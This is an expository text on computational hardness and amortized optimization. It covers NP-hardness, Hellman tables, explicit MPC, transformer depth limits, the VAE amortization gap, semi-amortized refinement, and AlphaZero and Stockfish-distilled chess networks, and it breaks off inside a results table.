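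A problem is *NP-hard* if a program can translate every NP problem into it in polynomial time, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Subset sum is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether the van has a route that takes less than three hours. A fast method for either would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but the question was still open when Fortnow wrote on 3 December 2026.

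A *one-way function* has to meet a stricter condition. It is easy to compute, but any polynomial-time program given its output for a random input has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. Multiplying two large primes and subset sum with suitably chosen random weights are standard candidates. NP-completeness alone would not be enough, because nearly all instances of an NP-complete problem could still be easy. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

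### Planning among obstacles

A formula gave the joint angles for the two-link arm on an empty table. Among obstacles, the arm also needs a collision-free path from its current pose to the new one. One method divides each joint's range into one-degree steps and searches the resulting grid of poses. With two joints, the grid has 129,600 poses, which a computer can handle easily, but with six joints it has about 2 × 10¹⁵.

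John Reif proved in 1979 that planning the motion of jointed bodies among obstacles is PSPACE-hard if the number of joints can grow. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. It contains all of NP, so a fast method for Reif's problem would also prove that P = NP. If the number of joints is fixed, the work grows only polynomially with the number of obstacles, with an exponent that rises with the number of joints. Real arms usually have six or seven joints, and planners that connect randomly sampled poses often find a path in well under a second. But when such a planner fails to find a path, it can't show that none exists.

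In Sokoban, a puzzle game that researchers also use to study trained networks, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares and can never pull them. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that the game is PSPACE-complete. Ten boxes and a player on 50 free squares can be arranged in about 400 billion ways. A planner can prune many of these, such as any with a box stuck in an unmarked corner. But for some specially built levels, even the shortest solution is exponentially long in the size of the warehouse, so no program could print it in polynomial time.

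Difficulty grows with the number of joints in one case and with the size of the warehouse in the other. Both measures are defined independently of search, as the weak form of the claim requires.

### What advance work can buy

Amortization means doing the work in advance, and its extreme case is a complete table of answers. For a function f with N = 10¹² possible inputs, the table needs 10¹² entries, but each inversion then takes a single lookup. Without a table, each inversion takes 5 × 10¹¹ trials on average.

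Martin Hellman described a compromise in 1980, for recovering encryption keys. Suppose that the outputs of f are numbers in the same range as its inputs, so that a program can feed an output back in. The method then has four steps:

1. Start from a random input and apply f 10,000 times, each time to the previous output. Store only the first and last numbers of this chain.
2. Do the same for 10,000 starting points. The resulting table has 10,000 entries and covers up to 10⁸ inputs.
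3. Build 10,000 such tables, each with its own rule for relabelling outputs before feeding them back in. This takes 10¹² applications of f and leaves 10⁸ entries in memory.
4. To invert an output y, relabel it by each table's rule and continue the chain from there, for up to 10,000 steps, until it reaches a stored endpoint. Then go to the beginning of that chain and follow it until f produces y. The number fed in just before is the answer.

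For a chain that runs 3 → 8 → 1 → 5, with no relabelling, the table holds only the pair (3, 5). To find the input that gives 1, the program applies f to 1, gets the endpoint 5, restarts from 3, and finds that 8 leads to 1.

The separate tables are necessary because chains in the same table can merge. Once a table covers 10⁸ of the 10¹² numbers, each step of a new chain has a one in 10,000 chance of landing on a number already covered, so a chain of 10,000 steps will have about one such collision on average. After the collision, the new chain repeats the old one and covers no new numbers. Each table uses a different relabelling, so chains from two tables can cross without merging.

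Each inversion now takes roughly 10⁸ steps and 10⁸ units of memory, and the preparation takes as much computation as two average searches without a table. Because some overlaps remain, the tables cover only somewhat more than half of the inputs. The method also assumes that f scrambles its inputs about as well as a random function would. Fiat and Naor later proved a weaker trade-off that holds for any function. For this N, it requires roughly 10⁹ steps and 10⁹ units of memory. In both versions, the program still generates and tests numbers at run time, so the preparation reduces the search but doesn't remove it.

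*Explicit model predictive control* can remove the need to search over actions at run time. At every step, ordinary model predictive control works out the best sequence of actions over the next several steps, within limits such as the strength of a motor, carries out the first action, and then plans again. Bemporad, Morari, Dua and Pistikopoulos showed in 2002 that if the dynamics and limits are linear and the cost is quadratic, the possible states divide into regions with flat boundaries, and a single linear formula gives the best first action in each region. The regions differ in which limits the best plan reaches. An engineer can compute all the regions and their formulas in advance, so at run time the controller only has to find the region that contains the current state and evaluate its formula.

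For the cart that can move at most one unit per step, the table has three regions. Beyond 1.618 on either side of the marker, the cart moves one unit towards it, and in between the rule is still −0.618x. Larger problems can need far more regions. At each step of a plan, one motor can be at its upper limit, its lower limit or neither, which allows 59,049 combinations over ten steps and about 3.5 billion over 20. Most combinations never occur (the cart uses 21 of the 59,049, and these reduce to the three rules), but in the worst case the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of limits. In 2010, Wang and Boyd thought the method suited systems with no more than about five state variables. The table also applies only to the costs and limits used to compute it, so changing either usually means computing it again.

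### A limit on stored solutions

Tables are only one way of storing solutions, and another method might take much less space. In 1980, Richard Karp and Richard Lipton published a theorem that applies to all such methods. It is about *circuits*, which are fixed arrangements of simple logical operations that each handle inputs of one length. A family of circuits contains one circuit for every input length, and it is polynomial-size if the number of operations grows no faster than a fixed power of the length. The theorem applies no matter how much effort it takes to design the circuits.

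The theorem's condition involves the *polynomial hierarchy*. An NP problem is to decide whether some plan works. A problem on the second level can be to decide whether some plan works whatever an opponent does, and each further level adds another turn for one side. Most complexity theorists believe that every level contains problems that are not in the levels below it. Karp and Lipton's theorem, as sharpened by Michael Sipser, is that if polynomial-size circuits solved every instance of an NP-complete problem, the hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

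A small circuit that solved NP problems could be extended into one that finds a good reply to an opponent's move whenever there is one. The statement "for every move by the opponent there is a good reply" would then be equivalent to "there is a small circuit whose reply to every move is good", which puts "there is" before "for every". In a longer statement, this reversal puts two "there is" clauses next to each other, where they merge into one, so three alternating clauses become two.

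That circuit is a solution map in the sense used here. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no polynomial-size family of circuits solves every instance of an NP-complete problem, so training cannot produce a polynomial-size family of networks that does. The same limit applies to a polynomial-time planner, because any polynomial-time program has an equivalent family of polynomial-size circuits. Search can therefore solve every instance only if it may run for longer than polynomial time.

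No one has proved the condition, because a proof that the hierarchy does not collapse would also show that P ≠ NP. The limits proved for general circuits without such a condition are far weaker. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) covers one from November 2026, which is that the size of circuits that check whether a list contains a repeated item must grow slightly faster than the length of the list.

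### Worst cases and typical cases

Even if the hierarchy doesn't collapse, the theorem only guarantees that small circuits fail on some instances, which may be rare or may not arise in practice. Applegate and colleagues found a provably shortest tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip, using about 136 years of processor time spread over many machines. Held and Karp's method would have needed more than 2⁸⁵⁰⁰⁰ steps. Applegate's program relied on pruning, which ruled out almost all tours without examining them.

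How hard a typical case is depends on where the cases come from. In *3-SAT*, a standard NP-complete problem, the input is a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies them all. In 1992, Mitchell, Selman and Levesque tested random lists of clauses and found that the hardest had about 4.3 clauses per variable. With far fewer clauses, solutions were plentiful and easy to find, and with far more, the program soon ran into contradictions. Fortnow therefore thinks that P ≠ NP could coexist with 3-SAT programs and neural networks that work well on the problems people care about.

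Good average performance is less reassuring when someone else picks the instances. An opponent who knows where a network fails can lead it into those situations, and a cryptographer chooses a distribution in which almost every instance seems hard. An estimate of how much computation a task will take therefore has to account for who or what sets the problems, as well as their class.

### Networks with a fixed number of layers

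A trained network is limited by its depth as well as its size. Depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. A *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all parts of the input in parallel. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in *TC⁰*. This class contains the problems that circuits with majority-vote gates can solve when the circuits' size grows at most polynomially with the input's length and their depth stays constant.

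Following five cups through 1,000 shuffles takes 1,000 steps if you take the shuffles one at a time. A parallel method combines the first shuffle with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, then combines the results in the same way, and finishes in ten rounds. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of shuffles. No fixed number of layers can handle sequences of every length unless TC⁰ is larger than most complexity theorists believe. A network with enough layers could still handle 1,000 shuffles, but this doesn't show whether training would find the method.

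Written intermediate steps relax the limit, because each step is fed back into the network and processed by all its layers again. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) shows that the gain depends on the number of steps. If that number grows only as the logarithm of the input length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the length, a slightly modified transformer can follow the cups. With polynomially many steps, such transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that ordinary transformers still can't solve problems outside TC⁰ with logarithmically many steps, but can simulate any computer program with no limit on steps.

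Extra layers can serve the same purpose. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that repeating a block of layers a number of times proportional to the logarithm of the input length is enough to follow the cups and to decide whether two points in a road network are connected.

A problem can require many steps without requiring search. Following the cups takes many operations, but each step has only one possibility to follow. A network that writes out its work may therefore be doing a long calculation without comparing any plans. Unless P = NP, polynomially many written steps would not be enough for it to solve every case of the van's problem.

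### How far to trust an estimate of hardness

The N/2 average for a black box is a proven minimum. Most other judgements of hardness are based on nobody having found a faster method, and some have recently changed. In 1999, Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the *exponential time hypothesis*, that the time needed to solve 3-SAT with n variables grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. Researchers based many other estimates on it. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that the hypothesis is false. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published a simpler, 18-page proof a month later.

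The result has had no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the faster of OpenAI's two algorithms still amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the result also gives nothing new for subset sum or for routing problems like the van's, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The result does, however, remove one reason to think that some other problems require exhaustive search. The hypothesis implied, for example, that trying all groups is essentially the best way to find a group of mutual friends. That may still be true, but it no longer follows from anything researchers believe about 3-SAT.

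Other recent results point towards hardness. The *determinant* and the *permanent* of a square table of numbers are both sums with one term for every way of pairing rows with columns, so a table with 30 rows gives about 2.7 × 10³² terms. The only difference is that half the determinant's terms have a minus sign. Because of those signs, a program can compute the determinant of a 30-row table in about 9,000 multiplications, while the best known methods for the permanent of a table with n rows take time that grows roughly as 2ⁿ. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI proved that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) calls this a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. His confidence that P ≠ NP had dropped from 97 to 95 per cent after the October result,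 and this one raised it to 96.

Experts can also underestimate how much computation a task needs. Many of Aaronson's colleagues had been extremely confident that the time needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n², but Aaronson (2026) reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI proved the right exponent is 9/4. Aaronson now feels that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off, whereas Fortnow doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime, "by man or machine".

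Published results may also lag behind what some people know. Basu and Sabin (2026) noted in late November, in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, that no AI had publicly broken a widely used encryption method. But Aaronson was "virtually certain" that AI companies were holding back at least one major cryptographic result. He based this on several sources he considered reliable, though he was much less sure what the result was.

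## Training a network to predict the solution

Hellman's tables and the precomputed controller both store exact results computed in advance. Amortization more often stores an approximation of such results in a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights on many cases, and at run time the network turns each new case into an answer with one fixed calculation.

### Running a model backwards

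The method comes from statistics, where the task is to work out hidden causes from observed data. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) uses an example about bribed army officers. In a simplified version, a commander defects with probability 0.5. Each of his two subordinates defects with probability 0.7 if the commander does, and 0.3 if the commander stays loyal.

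It is easy to run this model forwards by tossing a coin for the commander and then a weighted coin for each subordinate. Inference runs it backwards, for example to find the probability that the commander has defected given that both subordinates have. The probability that all three defect is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.245, and the probability that only the subordinates do is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045, so the probability that the commander has defected is 0.245/(0.245 + 0.045), or about 0.84. The sum in the denominator has only two terms because there is one hidden cause. With thirty hidden causes, each present or absent, it can have about a billion terms, and every new observation needs a new sum.

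A *recognition network* learns the backward map from examples. Suppose a program runs the model forwards 10,000 times and records what all three officers did. Both subordinates defect in about 2,900 of the runs, and the commander also defects in about 2,450 of those. A network trained on these records to predict the commander's choice from the subordinates' choices will give a probability of about 0.84 that the commander defected when both subordinates did, although nobody has programmed it with Bayes' rule.

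Dayan, Hinton and colleagues proposed an early design of this kind in *The Helmholtz Machine* (1995). Their starting point was that all but the simplest models can generate each pattern in exponentially many ways. A Helmholtz machine has generative connections, which produce data from causes, and recognition connections, which infer causes from data. One way to train it alternates between two phases. In the "wake" phase, the recognition connections infer causes for real data, and the generative connections learn to reproduce the data from those causes. In the "sleep" phase, the generative connections produce data whose causes are known, and the recognition connections learn to recover those causes, as in the officer example.

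The term "amortized inference" came later. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) used it to mean doing computation in advance so that a wide range of later queries would be fast. At about the same time, Kingma and Welling introduced the *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which made the method standard in deep learning. The VAE's recognition network, or encoder, turns an image into a probability distribution over a few dozen hidden numbers, and its decoder turns those numbers back into an image. The two networks train together on a single objective.

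Gershman and Goodman tested whether people also reuse inferences. They asked 146 people to judge whether officers had defected. An easier question, about a commander with two subordinates, was a step towards a harder one about the general above him. Among people who saw the easier question first, each person's answer to it helped predict their answer to the harder one, with a correlation of 0.28. The correlation was not significant among people who saw the easier question second. In a second experiment, people also answered the harder question faster after answering the easier one. The correlation is weak, and it suggests that people look up a stored intermediate result, which is a simpler kind of reuse than training a network.

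### The general form

Inference is only one kind of optimization problem, and networks can learn to predict the solutions of others. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, gives a general form that covers many of them. Let x be the situation, y a candidate solution, and J(y; x) the cost of that solution, with less counting as better. Direct optimization solves

y*(x) = argmin over y of J(y; x)

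separately for each x. Amortization uses a network ŷ_θ, where θ stands for all of its weights, and chooses the weights that give the lowest average cost:

θ* = argmin over θ of E[J(ŷ_θ(x); x)]

E is the average over situations drawn from some distribution p(x). The function y* is the solution map from the earlier sections, and ŷ_θ approximates it.

For the cart, the cost of moving by u from position x is x² + u² + 1.618(x + u)². The smallest possible network has one weight, θ, and outputs θx. Its average cost is the average of x² times 1 + θ² + 1.618(1 + θ)², which is lowest at θ ≈ −0.618, so training gives the same number as the formula whatever positions the training data contain. It is unusual for the result not to depend on the data. When a network is too small to be right everywhere, the best weights make it more accurate on common cases and less accurate on rare ones, so its answers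 depend on p(x).

A network can predict a solution much faster than an optimizer can find one. Amos timed a VAE encoder on a batch of 1,024 images of handwritten digits. The encoder took 0.4 milliseconds, while an optimizer starting from scratch took 8 seconds to reach the same quality. Training a VAE requires solving such a batch at every step, so over a million steps, solving them would take about 7 minutes with the encoder and 93 days with the optimizer. Many policy networks have the same form, where x is a robot's state and y is its action. In Amos's test with a simulated humanoid, the policy network was about 1,000 times faster than optimizing the joint torques from scratch in each state.

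Amos also warns that amortization "does not magically solve otherwise intractable optimization problems". In most of the successful cases, a conventional method could already solve each problem, and the difficulty was having to solve millions of them.

### Solved examples or the objective itself

There are two main ways to train such a network. In *regression-based* training, a program first solves many cases by a slower method, and the network then learns to minimize the average squared distance between its outputs and those solutions. In *objective-based* training, which the formula for θ* describes, the program computes the cost J of the network's output and adjusts the weights to lower it, without needing precomputed solutions.

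Solved examples can take a lot of work to produce, but once they exist, the network can be trained without the objective. This helps if J is slow to compute or unknown. In robotics, engineers often train a policy network to copy an expert's recorded actions (*behavioural cloning*), without writing down what the expert was trying to achieve.

The disadvantage is that an output's distance from the solution can be a poor guide to its objective value. Suppose we want to minimize J = y₁² + 100y₂², whose solution is (0, 0). Regression treats the outputs (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) as equally good because they are equally far from the solution, but J is 0.01 for the first and 1 for the second. Objective-based training distinguishes them, but it usually needs the gradient of J and can settle in a local minimum, where small changes to the output bring no improvement.

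*Fast and Robust Likelihood-Guided Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) applies the objective-based method to restoring damaged images. The conventional procedure solves an optimization problem for each image at run time. The paper instead trains a network beforehand to minimize the same objective over many clean images and many kinds of damage. At run time, a single pass through the network replaces each optimization.

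### The amortization gap

How much accuracy does the network's guess give up? Researchers have studied this most closely for VAEs, where the loss splits into two parts.

Let z be the hidden causes of an observation x, and let q(z) be the distribution that the encoder proposes for them. For any z, p(x) = p(x, z)/p(z|x). Taking logarithms, adding and subtracting log q(z), and averaging over values of z drawn from q gives

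log p(x) = L[q] + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z|x)), where L[q] = E[log p(x, z) − log q(z)]

The last term in the first equation is the KL divergence of the proposal from the true answer. It can't be negative, so L[q] is never greater than log p(x), which is why it's called the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO. Since log p(x) doesn't depend on q, raising the ELBO by changing q always brings q closer to the true answer.

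In practice, q has to come from a family of simple distributions, usually bell curves that treat the hidden numbers as independent. Let q* be the best member of that family for this particular x, and q the one that the network predicts. Then

log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q])

The first bracket is the *approximation gap*, the loss from using a family that is too simple. The second is the *amortization gap*, the loss from using the network's prediction instead of optimizing each case separately.

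For example, suppose a courier has a rough weight for each of two parcels and a more precise weight for both together. If one parcel is heavier than estimated, the other is probably lighter. Let the correlation between the two weights be −0.8, and let each have a standard deviation of 1 kilogram. The best pair of independent bell curves then has an approximation gap of −½ log(1 − 0.8²), or 0.51 nats. A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, and a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. If the network's only error is that its estimate for one parcel is off by half a kilogram, the amortization gap is 0.5²/(2 × 0.36), or 0.35 nats.

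Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured both gaps. They trained VAEs on three sets of images and recorded the ELBO that the encoder achieved. They then optimized q separately for each of 1,000 images (100 for the colour photographs), starting each time from the same neutral distribution instead of the encoder's output. To estimate log p(x), they took the higher of two lower bounds, each computed with a slow sampling method.

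| Images | Approximation gap (nats) | Amortization gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Items of clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Simplified colour photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 |

The amortization gap was larger than the approximation gap on the harder images. This is partly because the decoder trains alongside the encoder and learned to generate data whose true causes the simple family could describe well, which kept the approximation gap small. The sizes of the gaps therefore depend on how the whole system was trained, as well as on the task.

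A larger encoder reduced the amortization gap from 4.22 to 3.09 nats on the clothing images it was trained on. On new images, the larger encoders did less well because they had overfitted. Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *Amortized Inference Regularization*, instead restricted the encoder, for example by adding random noise to its inputs during training. On new images, this cut the total inference error from 8.54 to 6.34 nats for digits and from 28.90 to 23.40 for silhouettes of objects, but the error rose slightly for handwritten characters.

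These networks were tiny by present standards, but the gap has not disappeared. *CogFormer* (2026) trained single networks to estimate the parameters of many related models of cognition, instead of the usual one network per model. Their errors stayed within about 15 per cent of those of the specialized networks. The two kinds of network gave very similar estimates of individual parameters, but detectably different estimates of how the parameters vary together. More simulated training data reduced the difference.

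The design of the network matters too. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) studied networks that predict the rest of a curve from a set of data points. Many such networks summarize the points by averaging them, which discards information about how they vary together. By the paper's fitted rates, ten times as many points reduced the amortization gap about 6-fold with plain averaging and about 56-fold when the summary kept that information. Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference*, added a second network that adjusts the encoder's weights for each input. This improved the ELBO on new images, and the encoder still needed only a single pass.

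A large gap can come from incomplete training as well as from a network that is too small. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) divides the error into three parts, separating error that no setting of the encoder's weights could remove from error that remains because training hasn't yet found better weights. Cremer and colleagues' figures combine these two. A bigger or better-designed network can reduce the first, and longer or better training can reduce the second.

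### Refining the network's guess

A system doesn't have to accept the network's first answer. Amos calls a model *fully amortized* if it never consults the objective at run time, and *semi-amortized* if it does. A typical semi-amortized method works like this:

1. The network predicts a starting point, y₀ = ŷ_θ(x).
2. The program computes the gradient of J at the current point and takes a small step downhill, from y₀ to y₁, then to y₂, and so on.
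3. After K steps, it returns the result.

This is pure prediction when K = 0, but with a large K it is gradient descent from a good starting point, which is a light form of search.

*Meta Optimal Transport* (Amos, Luise et al., 2023) tested this on the problem of finding the cheapest way to move goods from many suppliers to many customers. For locations on a sphere, a standard solver took 0.88 seconds from its usual starting point and 0.078 seconds from the network's guess. Producing the guess took about 0.00005 seconds. *ELPAC* (2026) reports a gain in accuracy. Its encoder estimates how far a disease has progressed in each patient, and 50 refinement steps on each patient's own data strengthened the correlation between the model's severity scores and a standard cognitive test by about 13.6 per cent. The refinement required no diagnoses or retraining.

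Storing more solutions in advance can reduce the number of steps needed at run time. In *Memory–Computation Tradeoffs in Semi Amortized Parametric Optimization*, Pan, Castellano and colleagues (2026) quantified this tradeoff for a method that looks up the nearest stored solution and refines it by gradient descent. If d numbers describe each problem and each step multiplies the remaining error by ρ, then for strongly bowl-shaped objectives, each extra step multiplies the number of stored solutions needed for a given accuracy by about ρᵈ. With d = 5 and ρ = 0.9, ten extra steps reduce the number needed by a factor of about 190. For objectives that are flatter near the minimum, storing more solutions has no benefit beyond a certain number of steps.

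Another kind of hybrid divides the unknowns between two methods. In *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (2026), trained networks propose values for some of the unknowns and a conventional sampling method updates the rest. The program cycles through all the unknowns repeatedly, using the latest values each time. Because the networks are reusable, a statistician who changes one component of a model may not have to retrain all of them.

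Refinement improves the score, which helps only if the score is accurate. In reinforcement learning, J is often a network's estimate of how well an action will turn out. Amos warns that a better optimizer can find actions whose value the estimate exaggerates, and so perform worse on the real system than a weaker optimizer would.

### When training pays for itself

Suppose that training a network takes 1,000,000 seconds of computation, that a search takes 10 seconds per query, and that a prediction takes 0.01 seconds. After N queries, search has cost 10N seconds and the network 1,000,000 + 0.01N. The two are equal when

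N = 1,000,000/(10 − 0.01) ≈ 100,100

Search uses less computation when the number of queries is below the break-even point. After a million queries, the network has used about a tenth as much computation as search. If the system also spends one second refining each guess, the break-even point rises only to about 111,200 queries.

The training time has to include the time spent producing the training data. At 10 seconds per search, a million seconds would produce only 100,000 solved examples and leave no time for the training itself. If the examples come from the same search that the network replaces, the network can't save time overall until it has answered more queries than it had examples. Objective-based training avoids this limit.

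The number of problems needed to recover the training time varies widely in practice. Amos and colleagues ran all their experiments in a few hours on one graphics processor. If training took three of those hours, the network for locations on a sphere would make up that time after about 13,500 problems. For pairs of digit images, the standard solver needed only 0.0045 seconds and the network's guess saved about half of that, so making up three hours of training would take nearly five million problems.

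The calculation also assumes that the task stays the same. If the owner changes the objective every 50,000 queries and has to retrain the network each time, the total for the network in the first example never drops below the total for search. The owner may still prefer the network when answers are needed quickly. For example, a robot that has to react within a tenth of a second can't wait for a ten-second search.

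### The average of two right answers

The two-link arm can reach the point (1, 1) with shoulder and elbow angles of (0°, 90°) or (90°, −90°). Suppose an engineer trains a network on solved examples, and the examples for this target are split evenly between the two solutions. The output with the lowest average squared error is the mean of the two solutions, (45°, 0°), which puts the hand well past the target, at (1.41, 1.41).

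A bigger network or more data would only make it converge more exactly on the mean. The mean has an average error of 45² + 90² = 10,125 squared degrees. A network that always gave one of the correct solutions would have no error on half of the examples and 90² + 180² = 40,500 on the other half, for an average of 20,250, so a correct answer has twice the training error of the useless mean.

Amos notes that regression can fail in this way whenever a case has several solutions. The simplest remedy is to make the examples consistent, for instance by keeping only solutions with a positive elbow angle. The network can also predict a probability distribution over solutions, which can have two peaks. A third remedy is to train on the objective. If J is the squared distance from the hand to the target, J is 0 for both correct solutions and 0.34 for their average, so training does not favor the average.

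Refining the answer at run time may not help. The gradient of J is exactly zero at (45°, 0°), where the arm is straight and points at the target, so gradient descent starting there doesn't move. Turning the shoulder either way moves the hand further from the target's direction, and a very slight bend of the elbow hardly changes the hand's distance from the shoulder. This point isn't a minimum, though, and a small random bend of the elbow, with a matching turn of the shoulder, is enough to start the hand moving towards the target.

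### Cases unlike the training data

A fully amortized network does not evaluate the objective at run time, so it cannot use it to correct its output. Suppose the arm's network was trained only on targets within reach and is then given (2, 1), which is out of reach. The formula fails visibly for this target, but the network still outputs two angles, and nothing in the output shows that no solution exists.

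Or suppose that a mechanic replaces the first link with one 1.2 metres long. For the target (1, 1), a network that has learned the first solution still gives (0°, 90°), which now puts the hand at (1.2, 1). A controller that measured the hand's position and scored its distance from the target could detect the 20-centimetre miss and adjust the joints. A planner that lacked this measurement and still had the old length in its forward model would make the same mistake as the network. Having an objective at run time helps only if the program can evaluate it correctly in the new situation.

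Predictions can also degrade gradually. *Amortized Set Prediction for Inverse IFS Reconstruction from Density Maps* (2026) trained a network to recover the few simple rules that generate a fractal from a picture of it. Refining the network's guess gave better results than optimizing from random starting points, even when the random starts had twice the computation. The size of this advantage depended on how closely the test pictures resembled the training pictures. On an outside set of fractals that broke several assumptions of the training data at once, the program could still refine its guesses against the objective. The refined guesses matched the average accuracy of a leading conventional optimizer and failed less often, although that optimizer got closer on most individual pictures.

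Changing the goal raises the same difficulty. The arm's network takes the target as an input, so it can handle a new target. But if someone puts a post at (1, 0), where the first solution places the elbow, the network has no input that represents the post. A search program needs only an extra term in its objective to avoid it. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) points out that, even without such changes, the best network training finds in practice may differ systematically from the exact answer.

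As a safeguard, Amos suggests computing J for each prediction and sending the case to a slower solver if the value is too high. Evaluating J once usually takes far less computation than a search. In the break-even example, if 5 per cent of the predictions failed this check and each failure required a 10-second search, the network would still save time overall after about 105,400 queries.

This works well for the arm, where the best possible cost is known to be zero for any target within reach, but less well for the delivery van. A program can easily add up the driving time of a predicted route and reject one that misses an address. But the total doesn't show whether a quicker route exists, so the check could accept a route that takes twice as long as necessary.

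## Deciding how much search to leave at run time

A program that refines a network's guess usually uses the improved answer once and discards it. Some game-playing programs instead train the network on the improved answers so that its next guesses are better. Their designers must then decide how much refinement to keep at run time, because the network may have become good enough without it.

### Monte Carlo tree search

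*Monte Carlo tree search* looks ahead by building a tree of possible positions, one position at a time, and puts most of its effort into the moves that have turned out best so far. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used it in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position s and outputs a probability P(s, a) for each move a, known as the *prior*, and a value v, which predicts the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The search consists of many simulations, each with three steps:

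1. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly takes the move with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. Q is the average value found so far after that move, and U is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits.
2. The program adds the new position to the tree and runs the network on it once, which gives its value and the priors for the moves that follow.
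3. It then goes back along the path, adds one visit to each move, and includes the new value in each average. The sign of the value alternates, because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

*Diversifying AI* (2023), a later paper on AlphaZero, gives the bonus as

U(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where N(s) is the number of visits to the position, N(s, a) is the number of times the program has tried the move there, and c sets how much it explores.

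Suppose a player can move a knight, a bishop or a pawn, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The resulting positions are worth 0.1, 0.5 and 0 to the player. Let c = 1 and let Q start at 0. Count the network's evaluation of the current position as its first visit, and assume that later visits find the same values. The first two simulations try the knight. By the third, the bishop's bonus has grown to 0.52 and the knight's total has fallen to 0.45, so the program tries the bishop and finds the higher value. After 99 simulations, the knight has 13 visits, the bishop 85 and the pawn 1. The program plays the bishop, although the network's first choice was the knight.

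### Training the network on its own search

AlphaZero starts with random weights and improves them in a loop:

1. The program plays against itself, with 800 simulations before each move. It adds some noise to the priors so that it also tries moves the network considers unlikely.
2. For every position, it stores the share of visits that each move received, π(a). When the game ends, it also stores the result z, which is −1, 0 or 1.
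3. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log P(s, a), plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term brings the value closer to the actual result, and the second brings the priors closer to the visit shares.
4. It plays further games with the updated network.

In the example, training moves the priors from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 towards 0.13, 0.86 and 0.01. The next search favours the bishop from the start and can use its simulations on the opponent's replies. Each round of the loop compresses some of the search into the policy, and the next search starts from that policy. This is a form of regression-based amortization in which the solver that produces the examples improves along with the network.

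The loop works because, as *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains, the search concentrates its visits on the moves with the highest values. If those values are wrong, the network learns the wrong moves until the results of real games correct them. This correction can be slow, because a game provides a new policy target at every move but only one result.

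AlphaZero trained its chess network for nine hours on 44 million games, then played 100 games against the 2016 version of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, without losing any. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging over many positions helped, because errors in the network's values tend to cancel out. Stockfish scores a position by the best play for both sides, which can carry the largest error in the tree back to the current position.

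### How much of a search engine fits into a network

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran the reference experiment on whether a trained network could play chess well without tree search, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate each legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion move values and would have taken about 8,864 days if the evaluations had been run one at a time. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the values.

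Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament between this network, its teacher, and two other programs, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, each with and without its tree search. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method. The results are Elo ratings, on which a player rated 400 higher than an opponent can expect to score about 91 per cent of the available points.

| System | Without tree search | With search |
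|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter network and its Stockfish teacher | 2299 | 2711 |
| AlphaZero: policy alone, then 400 simulations | 1777 | 2470 |
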